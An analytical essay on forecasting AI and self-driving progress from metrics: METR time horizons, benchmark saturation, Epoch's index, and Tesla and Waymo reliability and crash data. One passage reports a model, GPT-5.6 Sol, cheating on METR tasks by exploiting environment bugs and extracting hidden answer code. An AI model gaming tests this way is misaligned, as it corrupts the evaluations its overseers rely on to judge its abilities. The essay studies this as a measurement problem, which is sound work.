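These are not quite the chances of reaching the threshold by the stated time, because growth is irregular even while a trend lasts. Suppose that yearly growth varies with a standard deviation of one doubling. With seven years of data, Farmer and Lafond's simple formula gives a two-year forecast error with a standard deviation of 1.6 doublings, or about six months' growth. Even if the trend continues, it could easily reach the threshold half a year early or late.

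The 78% figure may also wrongly combine a four-month doubling time, which dates only from 2024, with the seven-year length of the full record. At the full record's seven-month doubling time, six doublings take three and a half years, and a seven-year trend has a 67% chance of lasting that long.

A more consistent forecast pairs each growth rate with the length of time that rate has held. The fast trend has a 50% chance of lasting the roughly two years needed to reach the threshold. If it ends sooner but growth never drops below the older pace, capability still reaches the threshold within about three and a half years. The overall chance of reaching it by then is at least 67%. The remaining third includes both a plateau below the threshold and slower growth that reaches it later, and Lindy's rule provides no way to divide the probability between them.

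## Bounded scores, unbounded scales and false plateaus

A trend can also seem to end because of the metric. Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks, scored by the percentage a system gets right. No system can score above 100%, so scores have to flatten even if the underlying capability keeps growing. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that the results no longer distinguish them.

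### From time horizons to test scores

METR's time-horizon formula shows how saturation comes about. It is simplest to write in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · log₂(h / t)

As before, p is the chance of success, h the 50% time horizon and t the task length. The term log₂(h / t) is the number of doublings from the task length to the horizon, and is negative if the task is longer than the horizon. The slope β is the gain in log-odds per doubling. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) gives an average slope of about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, so each doubling multiplies the odds of success by e^0.6, or about 1.8. (With natural logarithms instead of log₂, the same slope is about 0.87.) An 80% chance of success requires log-odds of 1.39, which takes 2.3 doublings at this slope. The 80% horizon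 is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which agrees with the ratio Kwa and colleagues measured.

Now suppose that the horizon doubles every T months and equals the task length at date d₀. At a later date d, it exceeds the task length by (d − d₀)/T doublings, so

p = σ(β(d − d₀)/T)

If all tasks on a test have the same length, p is also the expected score. Exponential growth in the horizon therefore produces a logistic curve in the score, with its inflection point at 50%.

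The odds are 1 to 9 at a score of 10% and 9 to 1 at 90%, so the log-odds have to rise by 2 ln 9, or 4.39. With β = 0.6, this takes 7.3 doublings. The score therefore goes from 10% to 90% in about 29 months if each doubling takes four months, or 51 months if each takes seven.

The table follows a test made up of one-hour tasks, with β = 0.6 and a four-month doubling time.

| Year | Time horizon | Score | Gain in the year |
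|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 seconds | 3% | – |
| 1 | 7.5 minutes | 14% | 12 points |
| 2 | 1 hour | 50% | 36 points |
| 3 | 8 hours | 86% | 36 points |
| 4 | 64 hours | 97% | 12 points |
| 5 | 512 hours | 99.6% | 2 points |

The horizon grows eightfold every year. In the last year it grows from less than two weeks of human work to about three months, while the score rises by 2 points.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, a range that includes the 29 months calculated here. Kwa and colleagues add that individual benchmarks saturate faster and faster, as the formula predicts when doubling times shrink. They also note that the makers of some benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam, kept only questions that the best models of the day got wrong. This selection makes scores start near the bottom of the curve.

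Most tests mix tasks of different lengths, and if those lengths are unevenly spread, scores can plateau in the middle of the scale. Suppose half the tasks take a human one second and the other half take 18 hours. By the formula, a system with a 32-second horizon scores 48%. Two years later, the horizon is 34 minutes and the score is 52%. The horizon has grown 64-fold, but someone who saw only the scores would think AI had stalled.

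### S-shaped scores as evidence of slowing

The March 2026 essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially* uses S-shaped scores to argue that AI progress is slowing. It replies to Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had drawn exponential curves through the scores on four benchmarks. The essay points out that these curves soon pass 100%, and that the curve for GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of human experts, would have done so around 21 April. It recommends a logistic curve instead.

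The objection to Mollick's curves is sound, because a percentage can't grow exponentially for long. But the essay also concludes that the data are evidence against continued exponential improvement in AI, which doesn't follow. Under METR's formula, an exponentially growing horizon produces a logistic score. If the essay is right that a logistic curve fits best, that is the result we would expect from an exponential trend.

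The essay considers this possibility for GPQA Diamond, a test of science questions on which scores had reached 94%, and then turns to benchmarks with more room for improvement, such as GDPval. It treats the latest gain on GDPval as a sign of slowing because GPT-5.4 scored 83%, only 12 points more than GPT-5.2 Thinking, and every earlier gain between models was bigger. In log-odds, though, going from 71% to 83% is a gain of 0.69. If β were 0.6, that would be slightly more than one doubling of the horizon in the 12 weeks between OpenAI's releases of the two models. Nobody has measured β for GDPval, so growth may not have been that fast, but the calculation shows that a smaller gain in points needn't mean slower progress.

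Humanity's Last Exam is better evidence for the essay's argument. No model on Mollick's chart had reached 40%, and below 50% a steadily doubling horizon should make scores accelerate. The essay reports no acceleration and suggests that a straight line would fit about as well as the exponential. The lack of acceleration could reflect a real slowdown, but the chart has only nine points and the fit was judged by eye.

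A more careful test is to convert each score to log-odds and plot the results against time. If METR's formula holds, steady exponential growth gives a straight line, and a line that bends downwards suggests that growth is slowing. Errors in the benchmark could also cause the bend. If 3% of the official answers are wrong, for example, even a perfect system will score about 97%.

A score that stalls well below 100% may have done so because the horizon stopped growing. If the horizon stopped at twice the length of the tasks, the score would settle at 65%. But a score can also stall because the unsolved tasks are far longer than the solved ones, as in the example with one-second and 18-hour tasks, so a forecaster would need to rule this out first.

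All of this assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Nguyen and Fithian found hardly any rise between 2 and 30 minutes, so scores in that range could depart from a logistic curve even if horizons doubled on schedule.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

A metric can also create a sudden jump. In 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities", which seemed absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from scoring that gives no credit unless the whole answer is right. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with the same probability. At 80% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 11% of the time. At 90% this rises to 35%, and at 99% to 90%. When Schaeffer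 and colleagues gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

The scoring doesn't explain every jump in performance. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their average prediction error in training fell below a certain level. The jumps remained even with smoother scoring.

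### Where METR's tasks run out

A time horizon has no maximum, so it avoids the 100% ceiling, but METR has to estimate it from a finite set of tasks. Only 31 of the tasks in the Time Horizon 1.1 set take humans eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for just five of those, and the rest are estimates. None of the tasks is longer than 30 hours. The 16-hour limit on reliable readings that METR added to its chart in May 2026 applies to this set.

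For a model with a one-hour horizon, plenty of shorter and longer tasks help locate the point where its success curve crosses 50%. For a model with a 20-hour horizon, nearly all the tasks are shorter, so the estimated crossing point depends on how steeply the curve falls, which the easier tasks largely determine.

Better results can lower a model's estimated time horizon. In an analysis of its own modelling assumptions, METR (2026) altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model never failed a task of under 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length.

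Errors in task length are another problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are therefore likely to be shorter than they look. A rough correction for this reduces Opus 4.6's horizon to about 7.6 hours, though METR warns against relying on the exact figure.

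Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR tried gave recent models shorter horizons, but these were still within the published confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two either way. At four months per doubling, a twofold error in the current horizon moves a forecast date by four months. An error in the trend matters more, and the trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its task set, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for newer models rose. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

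The reading for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

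| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The lowest and highest estimates are more than four doublings apart, or about a year and a half of growth at the recent pace. METR considers none of them robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. That was a sensible way to assess one model, but a forecaster can't use the judgement as new evidence for the trend, because METR partly relied on the trend to reach it.

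*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information on the update that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. According to the report, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a human about a working week, and this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update's longer tasks extend the range of the measure, but if that pace continues, the horizon will pass six months of human work within about 17 months.

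### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Benchmark scores can also provide a scale with no maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks by fitting a logistic curve to each:

score = σ(a(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise. The formula resembles METR's, except that difficulty is estimated from the scores instead of from human working times. If the same models do worse on one benchmark than on another, the fit gives the first a higher difficulty. Old and new models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale through other models that took both sets of tests.

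The unit and zero point of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. A straight line on the index therefore matches exponential growth in the horizon, so people who call AI progress "linear" and people who call it "exponential" may be looking at the same models.

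Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Models without reasoning training had gained 6 points a year. The index shows no plateau either, and its record rose by 15 points in the year to June 2026. At 5 points per doubling, 14 points a year implies a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's recent figures. Some of this agreement is expected, because the rate of 5 points per doubling came from comparing the two measures.

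The index has a problem similar to METR's at the top of its range. When a model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, a wide range of index values would fit that score almost equally well, so only the hardest benchmarks help to place the newest models. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which corresponds to more than one doubling of the time horizon. For o1, released 18 months earlier, the interval was less than 3 points wide. The intervals differ partly because Epoch fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, which makes scores further from 150 more uncertain.

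The index also shares the weaknesses of its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to do well on popular tests, and Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. A specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. Past scores also shift slightly whenever Epoch adds results and refits the whole set.

### Time horizons outside software

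METR's cross-domain study examined whether other kinds of work show the same exponential growth. METR used published scores from nine benchmarks and estimated how long each task takes a human. Where results were available for single tasks or difficulty levels, it estimated the horizon h and β together. Where only an overall percentage was available, which can't determine two unknowns, it assumed β = 0.6 and solved for the h that would give the reported score. It also allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests.

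On METR's own tasks, the shortcut's estimates were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. It did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems where the true β is much higher than 0.6. OpenAI's o4-mini scored high there, and the assumed slope made its estimated horizon far too long.

In science questions, competition mathematics and programming, horizons were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were much shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. Driving improved more slowly. The researchers found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

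These domains are not a random sample of human work. Benchmark tasks are usually cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on, and people may prefer to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, are mostly missing, according to the study. For a physical task, making coffee in the real world, METR puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon at only about two minutes.

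The study also shows when a time horizon is meaningless. The formula works only if tasks get harder for AI as they get longer for humans, and β measures how strongly they do. If β is small, a small change in the score implies a large change in the horizon. A rise from 50% to 60% implies that the horizon grew 1.6-fold if β is 0.6, but 6.5-fold if β is 0.15. The researchers excluded a benchmark from the main analysis if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models.

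Video length fails this test. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. That gives a β of only about 0.15, and on the same trend the model's score would not fall below 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long. A longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps, because the question stays the same length and a person can skip to the relevant part.

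To test whether irrelevant footage was hiding a relationship between length and success, the researchers ran GPT-4o mini on CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions that records how much of each video is relevant to the answer. The success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage (95% interval −2.1 to +0.3), so the length of that footage had little or no effect.

On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, o1's success rate also had no significant relationship with price. This is more surprising, because one would expect expensive jobs to take longer and be harder. METR has no explanation, and recommends reporting the share of the money that a model earns, or its average score, instead of a horizon in dollars.

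### Testing a metric before extending it

*AI Measurement Science*, from Stanford's AIMS Lab, criticizes the common practice of designing AI benchmarks without formal notions of validity, reliability or calibration. A forecaster can at least check a metric for four properties before extending its trend.

A metric needs room above the current values to show further progress. With β = 0.6, one doubling of the horizon adds about 15 points to a score of 50% but only about 1 point to a score of 97%. On a test of 100 tasks, random error is around 5 points at a score of 50% and 1.7 points at 97%. The test can therefore detect a doubling in the middle of the scale but not near the top.

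The metric also needs a stable relationship to the outcome being forecast. A constant ratio between the two does limited harm, because it shifts the forecast date without changing the growth rate. If the horizon on real work were always a tenth of the horizon on benchmarks, a forecast for real work would be about 13 months later at four months per doubling. In METR's own code, for example, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the maintainers did, and AI performance was in line with the contractors' times. Using the maintainers' times would shorten the measured horizon but not necessarily change its trend.

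A growing gap is worse than a constant one. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate, which suggests a constant gap. The OpenAI figures that Naam cites suggest that the gap is growing. These figures may be more relevant because they come from real work, but they cover only a few months.

Benchmarks made up of easily checked tasks raise the same concern. When METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in late 2026, it found that scores on the company's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers easily verified tasks and could overstate the real improvement. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's update, models fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that cannot be checked automatically.

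Repeated measurements of the same model should agree. METR ran its original tasks on two software platforms and got horizons of 9.2 and 6.0 minutes for GPT-4o, and 122 and 164 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These differences are within the confidence intervals, but they are large enough to affect a forecast that depends on one or two recent models. Spending also varies between entries. According to the essay on S-shaped scores, the leading entry on a benchmark of pencil puzzles cost $8.08 per attempt, while one from an earlier GPT-5 model cost $0.28. A series that includes both may partly track how much people were willing to spend.

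Finally, a metric should be hard to game, both by the model during the test and by its developer beforehand. About 15% of METR's tasks in the 1.1 set are public. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7, but changes most other models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the model is generally strong at the kind of optimisation problem that several of the tasks involve. Keeping tasks private reduces the risk of training on them, but it would not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol from looking for the answers during the test.

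## Measuring how well a car drives itself

Self-driving cars meet different traffic on every trip, whereas AI systems tested on a benchmark all get the same tasks. Developers and regulators therefore measure how often something goes wrong per mile. They mostly count takeovers while a human sits ready to take control, and they count crashes once the driver's seat is empty.

### Disengagements in California

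A disengagement happens when a human takes over from a self-driving system or the system hands control back. For years California required companies that tested on its roads to report every disengagement, along with the miles they drove each month. Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, explains that a takeover counted if the car had warned that it could not continue safely and legally, or if the backup driver decided without a warning that it could not.

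The number of disengagements depends on what a company tells its drivers. If one company's drivers take over at the first doubt and another's wait, the first company will report more disengagements even if the cars are equally good. Merkel warned that if regulators made approval depend on this number, companies might instruct drivers not to intervene in marginal cases.

The choice of routes matters as much. Suppose a car needs help every 10,000 miles in the suburbs and every 1,000 miles downtown. If it drives half its miles in each, it averages about 1,800 miles between disengagements. If the company raises the suburban share to 90%, the average rises to about 5,300 miles with no change in the software. Merkel thought it more likely that companies would start with easy conditions and add harder ones, which would hide real progress. He also noted that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company,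 was moving much of its testing to Arizona, where companies did not have to report disengagements.

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, add that disengagements per mile reflect both the car and its backup driver. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and pay less attention, so they may miss some of the moments when they should step in. A falling rate can therefore mean that the car makes fewer errors or that the driver catches fewer of them. The paper calls it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat disengagements per mile as a measure of safety.

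California has now dropped the measure. Its new rules, adopted on 28 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*), instead require companies to report system failures that affect the driving task. Stakeholders wanted the change to avoid overreporting of routine takeovers unrelated to safety, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must also supply data on immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles travelled (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*). The new measures are probably better, but the change ends the longest public series on self-driving, and forecasters can't simply join the new counts to the old ones.

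### Forecasts from software reliability models

While the series lasted, researchers tried to forecast it with software reliability growth models. Engineers developed these for ordinary programs, in which testers find faults, developers fix them, and failures become rarer. In the Musa-Okumoto model, each failure lowers the failure rate by the same percentage:

λ = λ₀e^(−θμ)

Here λ is the current number of failures per mile, λ₀ the number at the start, μ the expected number of failures so far, and θ the effect of each one. After τ test miles, the solution is

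μ = (1/θ) · ln(1 + λ₀θτ)

so the average distance between failures is 1/λ = 1/λ₀ + θτ. Reliability in this model rises in a straight line with the miles driven. It grows exponentially over time only if the test mileage does.

Merkel fitted the Musa-Okumoto model to the California reports of Waymo (1.4 million miles) and of Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company (141,000 miles). He compared it with a Gompertz curve, which caps the total number of failures. The typical error in the cumulative count of disengagements was about 2.5 for the Musa-Okumoto model in both cases, compared with 5.7 and 7.6 for the Gompertz curve.

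He then fitted the curves to the first two thirds of the months and compared their forecasts with the remaining months. The Musa-Okumoto forecasts were broadly right, though their confidence intervals were wide. Waymo had more disengagements than predicted, and Cruise had fewer. The fitting program found no plausible Gompertz curve, a common problem when estimating a ceiling from early data. The Waymo test was easier than it sounds because the company drove less in California in the later months, so the forecast covered fewer miles.

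Zhao and colleagues applied eight growth models to a longer Waymo record, with 528 disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, every model predicted how far the cars would travel before the next one. The reports gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the events at random within each month and repeated this to see whether the placement affected the results. If a model is well calibrated, the next disengagement comes sooner than the predicted median about half the time. Most of the models failed this check because they were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic, and Musa-Okumoto performed best. The researchers then corrected each model for its own past errors, which removed most of the bias and brought most of the models they compared into rough agreement.

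They still advise against using such forecasts to decide whether a car is safe. A software update can make the car worse, and the model's forecasts will not reflect this until the next failure, so good forecasts for earlier versions give no assurance about the latest one.

In the better models, the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles by the end of the data, in about 2018. If the failure rate is constant, the average is roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo's figure for 2023 was 17,311 miles per intervention, according to *Elon Musk praises the 'exponential improvement' he's seeing in Tesla's full self-driving* (Hetzner, 2025). By these figures, reliability less than doubled in five years, yet Waymo opened robotaxi services in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles during that time (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, *Rise of the machines*, 2026). The two averages are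 only loosely comparable, and harder test routes may explain much of the apparent slowdown. But a forecaster who had only the disengagement series could easily have mistaken the slowdown for a plateau.

### Tesla's miles between interventions

Tesla sells a system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which drives the car while the owner supervises. The company has never released its internal intervention data, so outsiders rely on a website where volunteers log their drives. In January 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, praised figures from this website, writing, "This is what exponential improvement looks like." According to Hetzner, the distance between critical interventions on highways had risen from 85 miles with version 12.5 to 724 miles with version 13.2 within half a year.

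A rise from 85 to 724 is 3.1 doublings, or one every two months. But any two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential, so we can't tell from these figures which kind of growth it was. The average for version 12.5 also included builds from before Tesla switched its highway driving to a neural network at the end of September 2024. Hetzner reports that progress looks much more linear when measured from the switch. In cities, the distance had risen only from 21 miles to 40.

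METR used the same tracker over a longer period and found a doubling time of about 20 months. To compare driving with software tasks, it had to turn miles into a time horizon. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. If disengagements come at a constant rate, with k minutes between them on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is

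e^(−t/k)

This equals one half when t = k · ln 2, so the 50% time horizon is about 0.69 times the average interval. It is shorter than the average because a few very long stretches pull the average up.

METR also weighted city and highway miles equally. The table applies METR's conversion to the figures for the two Tesla versions, assuming the versions are six months apart.

| Driving | Version 12.5 | Version 13.2 | Doubling time |
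|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85 miles, horizon 59 minutes | 724 miles, horizon 8.4 hours | 1.9 months |
| City | 21 miles, horizon 29 minutes | 40 miles, horizon 55 minutes | 6.5 months |
| Equal miles of each | 34 miles, horizon 35 minutes | 76 miles, horizon 79 minutes | 5.1 months |

Adding city driving makes the doubling time more than twice as long. With version 13.2, about 95% of the interventions in the mixed case happen in the city, so even perfect highway driving would raise the average distance between interventions only from 76 miles to 80. The factor ln 2 doesn't affect the doubling time because it shortens every horizon by the same percentage.

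Most of the remaining gap between five months and 20 months is probably due to the different periods covered. Musk's comparison covers a single jump between versions, while METR's trend also includes stretches with little progress. METR also refers to disengagements in general, but Musk's figures count only critical ones. METR warns that owners may use the system only where they expect it to work well. It also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla. If so, the 20-month figure describes Tesla's progress rather than that of the best self-driving available.

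### When failures become rare

Progress on the tracker has been faster since then. In an analysis on his blog, Roth puts version 14 at about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement in June 2026, on city and highway roads together. For the best-documented build of each earlier version, he gives these figures:

| Build | Miles per critical disengagement |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
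| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |

He estimates a doubling time of just under a year. That estimate relies heavily on the newest data, because each point in his fit has half the weight of the next. The last two points, 1,051 and 1,950 miles, carry three quarters of the weight, and both are for version 14. A fit covering only versions 10 to 12 would have given much slower growth.

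The tracker's figures also seem inconsistent. Hetzner's 40 city miles per critical intervention for version 13.2 can't describe the same performance as Roth's 395 miles for build 13.2.9. Roth says about 62% of the tracked miles are in cities, so with a critical intervention every 40 city miles, the overall average could not exceed 65 miles, however good the highway driving was. Either the later build was far better in cities or the two figures are based on different definitions of a critical intervention.

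Version 14.1 at first seemed to drive 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, but the figure fell sharply when Tesla released version 14.2 widely. Roth considered whether inexperienced owners had skewed the data, but excluding everyone with less than 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. He also found no general decline among the 17 testers with usable data on both version 13 and version 14, though they were not typical, since each had had at least one critical disengagement on each version. He attributes the 9,300-mile figure to a few early drives that happened to go well.

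The average distance between failures becomes harder to measure as a system improves. Suppose volunteers log 10,000 miles on a new build. If it fails every 100 miles on average, they will record about 100 failures, with random variation typically around 10%. If it fails every 10,000 miles on average, they should expect one failure, but they have a 37% chance of recording none and a 26% chance of recording two or more. With no failures, they can't calculate an average distance, and with two, their estimate is half the true figure. Keeping the random error around 10% takes about 100 failures, so the mileage needed grows in proportion to the average distance between failures, from 10,000 miles for the first build to a million for the second.

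Roth found that 76% of the tester records for version 14 contained no critical disengagement. He takes this as a sign of how good the software has become. It may be, but the figure also reflects how little many of the testers drove.

Takeovers are only a stand-in for crashes. Roth divides Tesla's figure of 5.3 million miles per major crash by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement and gets about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash. But humans were supervising when those crashes happened, so the ratio mostly reflects how well drivers and software work together. We can't use it to estimate how many of the 2,700 disengagements would have ended in a crash without supervision.

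### Crashes compared with human drivers

Cars without a driver can be compared with human drivers more directly. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel up to the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes in which an airbag deployed were also 82% rarer, and crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% rarer.

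Waymo's crash counts come from federally required reports and include crashes that were the other driver's fault. It builds the human benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic volumes in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, where its cars had driven few miles. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ a lot within a city.

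The comparison between Waymo and human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes for both. Police data contain about 1.8 vehicles per crash, so comparing human crashes per mile with Waymo's rate would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The injury benchmark also includes an estimate of crashes not reported to the police, which Waymo takes to be 32% of the total. Waymo concedes that this national estimate may not fit its cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be lower, by 74%.

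Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, removed minor Waymo crashes from the comparison instead of adding unreported human ones. They read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless or test vehicles from several companies, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of them to the police. Over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, driverless Waymos had 64 such crashes, or 68% fewer per mile than human drivers (95% interval 60 to 75%).

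For injury crashes, the two studies arrive at nearly the same overall reduction from quite different numbers.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis: Waymo / humans | Reduction | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo / humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% |
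| All locations | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 / 1.49 | 81% |

The human crash rate for San Francisco is five times as high in Waymo's analysis as in that of Teoh and colleagues. Unreported crashes explain only a small part of the difference. Most of it probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area, while Waymo gave extra weight to the dense districts that its cars serve. Waymo's choice seems fairer for comparing driving on the same streets, but it makes the result for any one city depend on a model of where crashes happen. For all police-reportable crashes, with or without injuries, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco.

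Another problem is that nearly half of the Waymos in their study's 64 crashes were empty, so fewer people were there to get hurt. Some of the reduction in injuries comes from the missing driver rather than better driving. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by just as much. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much smaller the injury reduction would be if every car were occupied.

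Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Teoh and colleagues point out that beating these averages doesn't make a car safe. A sober, attentive driver would be a harder standard, but nobody has the mileage data to calculate it properly. Insurance claims do allow a comparison with newer cars. Waymo cites a study covering 25 million miles, carried out with the reinsurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than recent models. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object that the cars keep to urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The comparison is therefore little evidence of how they would do elsewhere.

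As a forecasting metric, the percentage reduction in crashes saturates like a benchmark score. Going from 82% to 91% fewer injury crashes would double the average distance between them, now about 1.5 million miles. Waymo's published rates also combine every mile since the service began, so a sudden change in the newest software's performance would take time to appear.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

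Deaths are much rarer than injuries, and a car could in principle avoid minor crashes without avoiding fatal ones. In a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The calculation used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to Zhao and colleagues.

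Suppose that a self-driving car has exactly this rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For 95% confidence, this chance has to fall to 5%. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives

n = ln(20) / p = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The result means that a car no safer than a human would have at most a 5% chance of producing such a record. It does not mean that a car with this record has a 95% chance of being safer than a human, because calculating that probability requires a prior belief about the car's safety. Zhao and colleagues calculate that someone already 90% sure that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death, while someone only 10% sure would need 476 million, if both make the most cautious assumptions consistent with their beliefs.

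Showing a small improvement takes far more driving. If a car's true death rate is 20% below the human one, the RAND method requires about 5 billion miles to show it. Human drivers would cause about 54 deaths over that distance and the car about 43. The car's count would typically vary by about √43, or 6.6, by chance, so the difference of 11 is only just large enough for 95% confidence.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes the abstract of the RAND study, which concluded that existing fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the necessary miles. Waymo got close to 275 million miles about six years after opening its Phoenix service, because its fleet kept growing. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* reports that Waymo now drives about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it will have passed 275 million in July 2026. But RAND's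 point was that companies could not prove their cars safe this way before releasing them, and it was right, since Waymo collected most of its miles with paying passengers on board.

What the miles show depends on how many of them ended in a death. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports up to the end of 2024. Waymo had then driven only about 50 million driverless miles, and at RAND's human rate there was a 58% chance of seeing no deaths over that distance. Waymo's current data don't list fatal crashes separately. Its figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58, so at most three of the crashes it counts were fatal. (It leaves out cases for which it could not get a police report in time.)

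The human rate is also uncertain. In the areas and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice RAND's figure, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. The table gives the chance that a fleet with the human rate would have had so few fatal events in 271.3 million miles. A chance below 5% would show, with 95% confidence, that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate.

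| Fatal events | At RAND's rate (3.0 expected) | At the local rate (6.0 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 21% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 43% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 66% | 15% |

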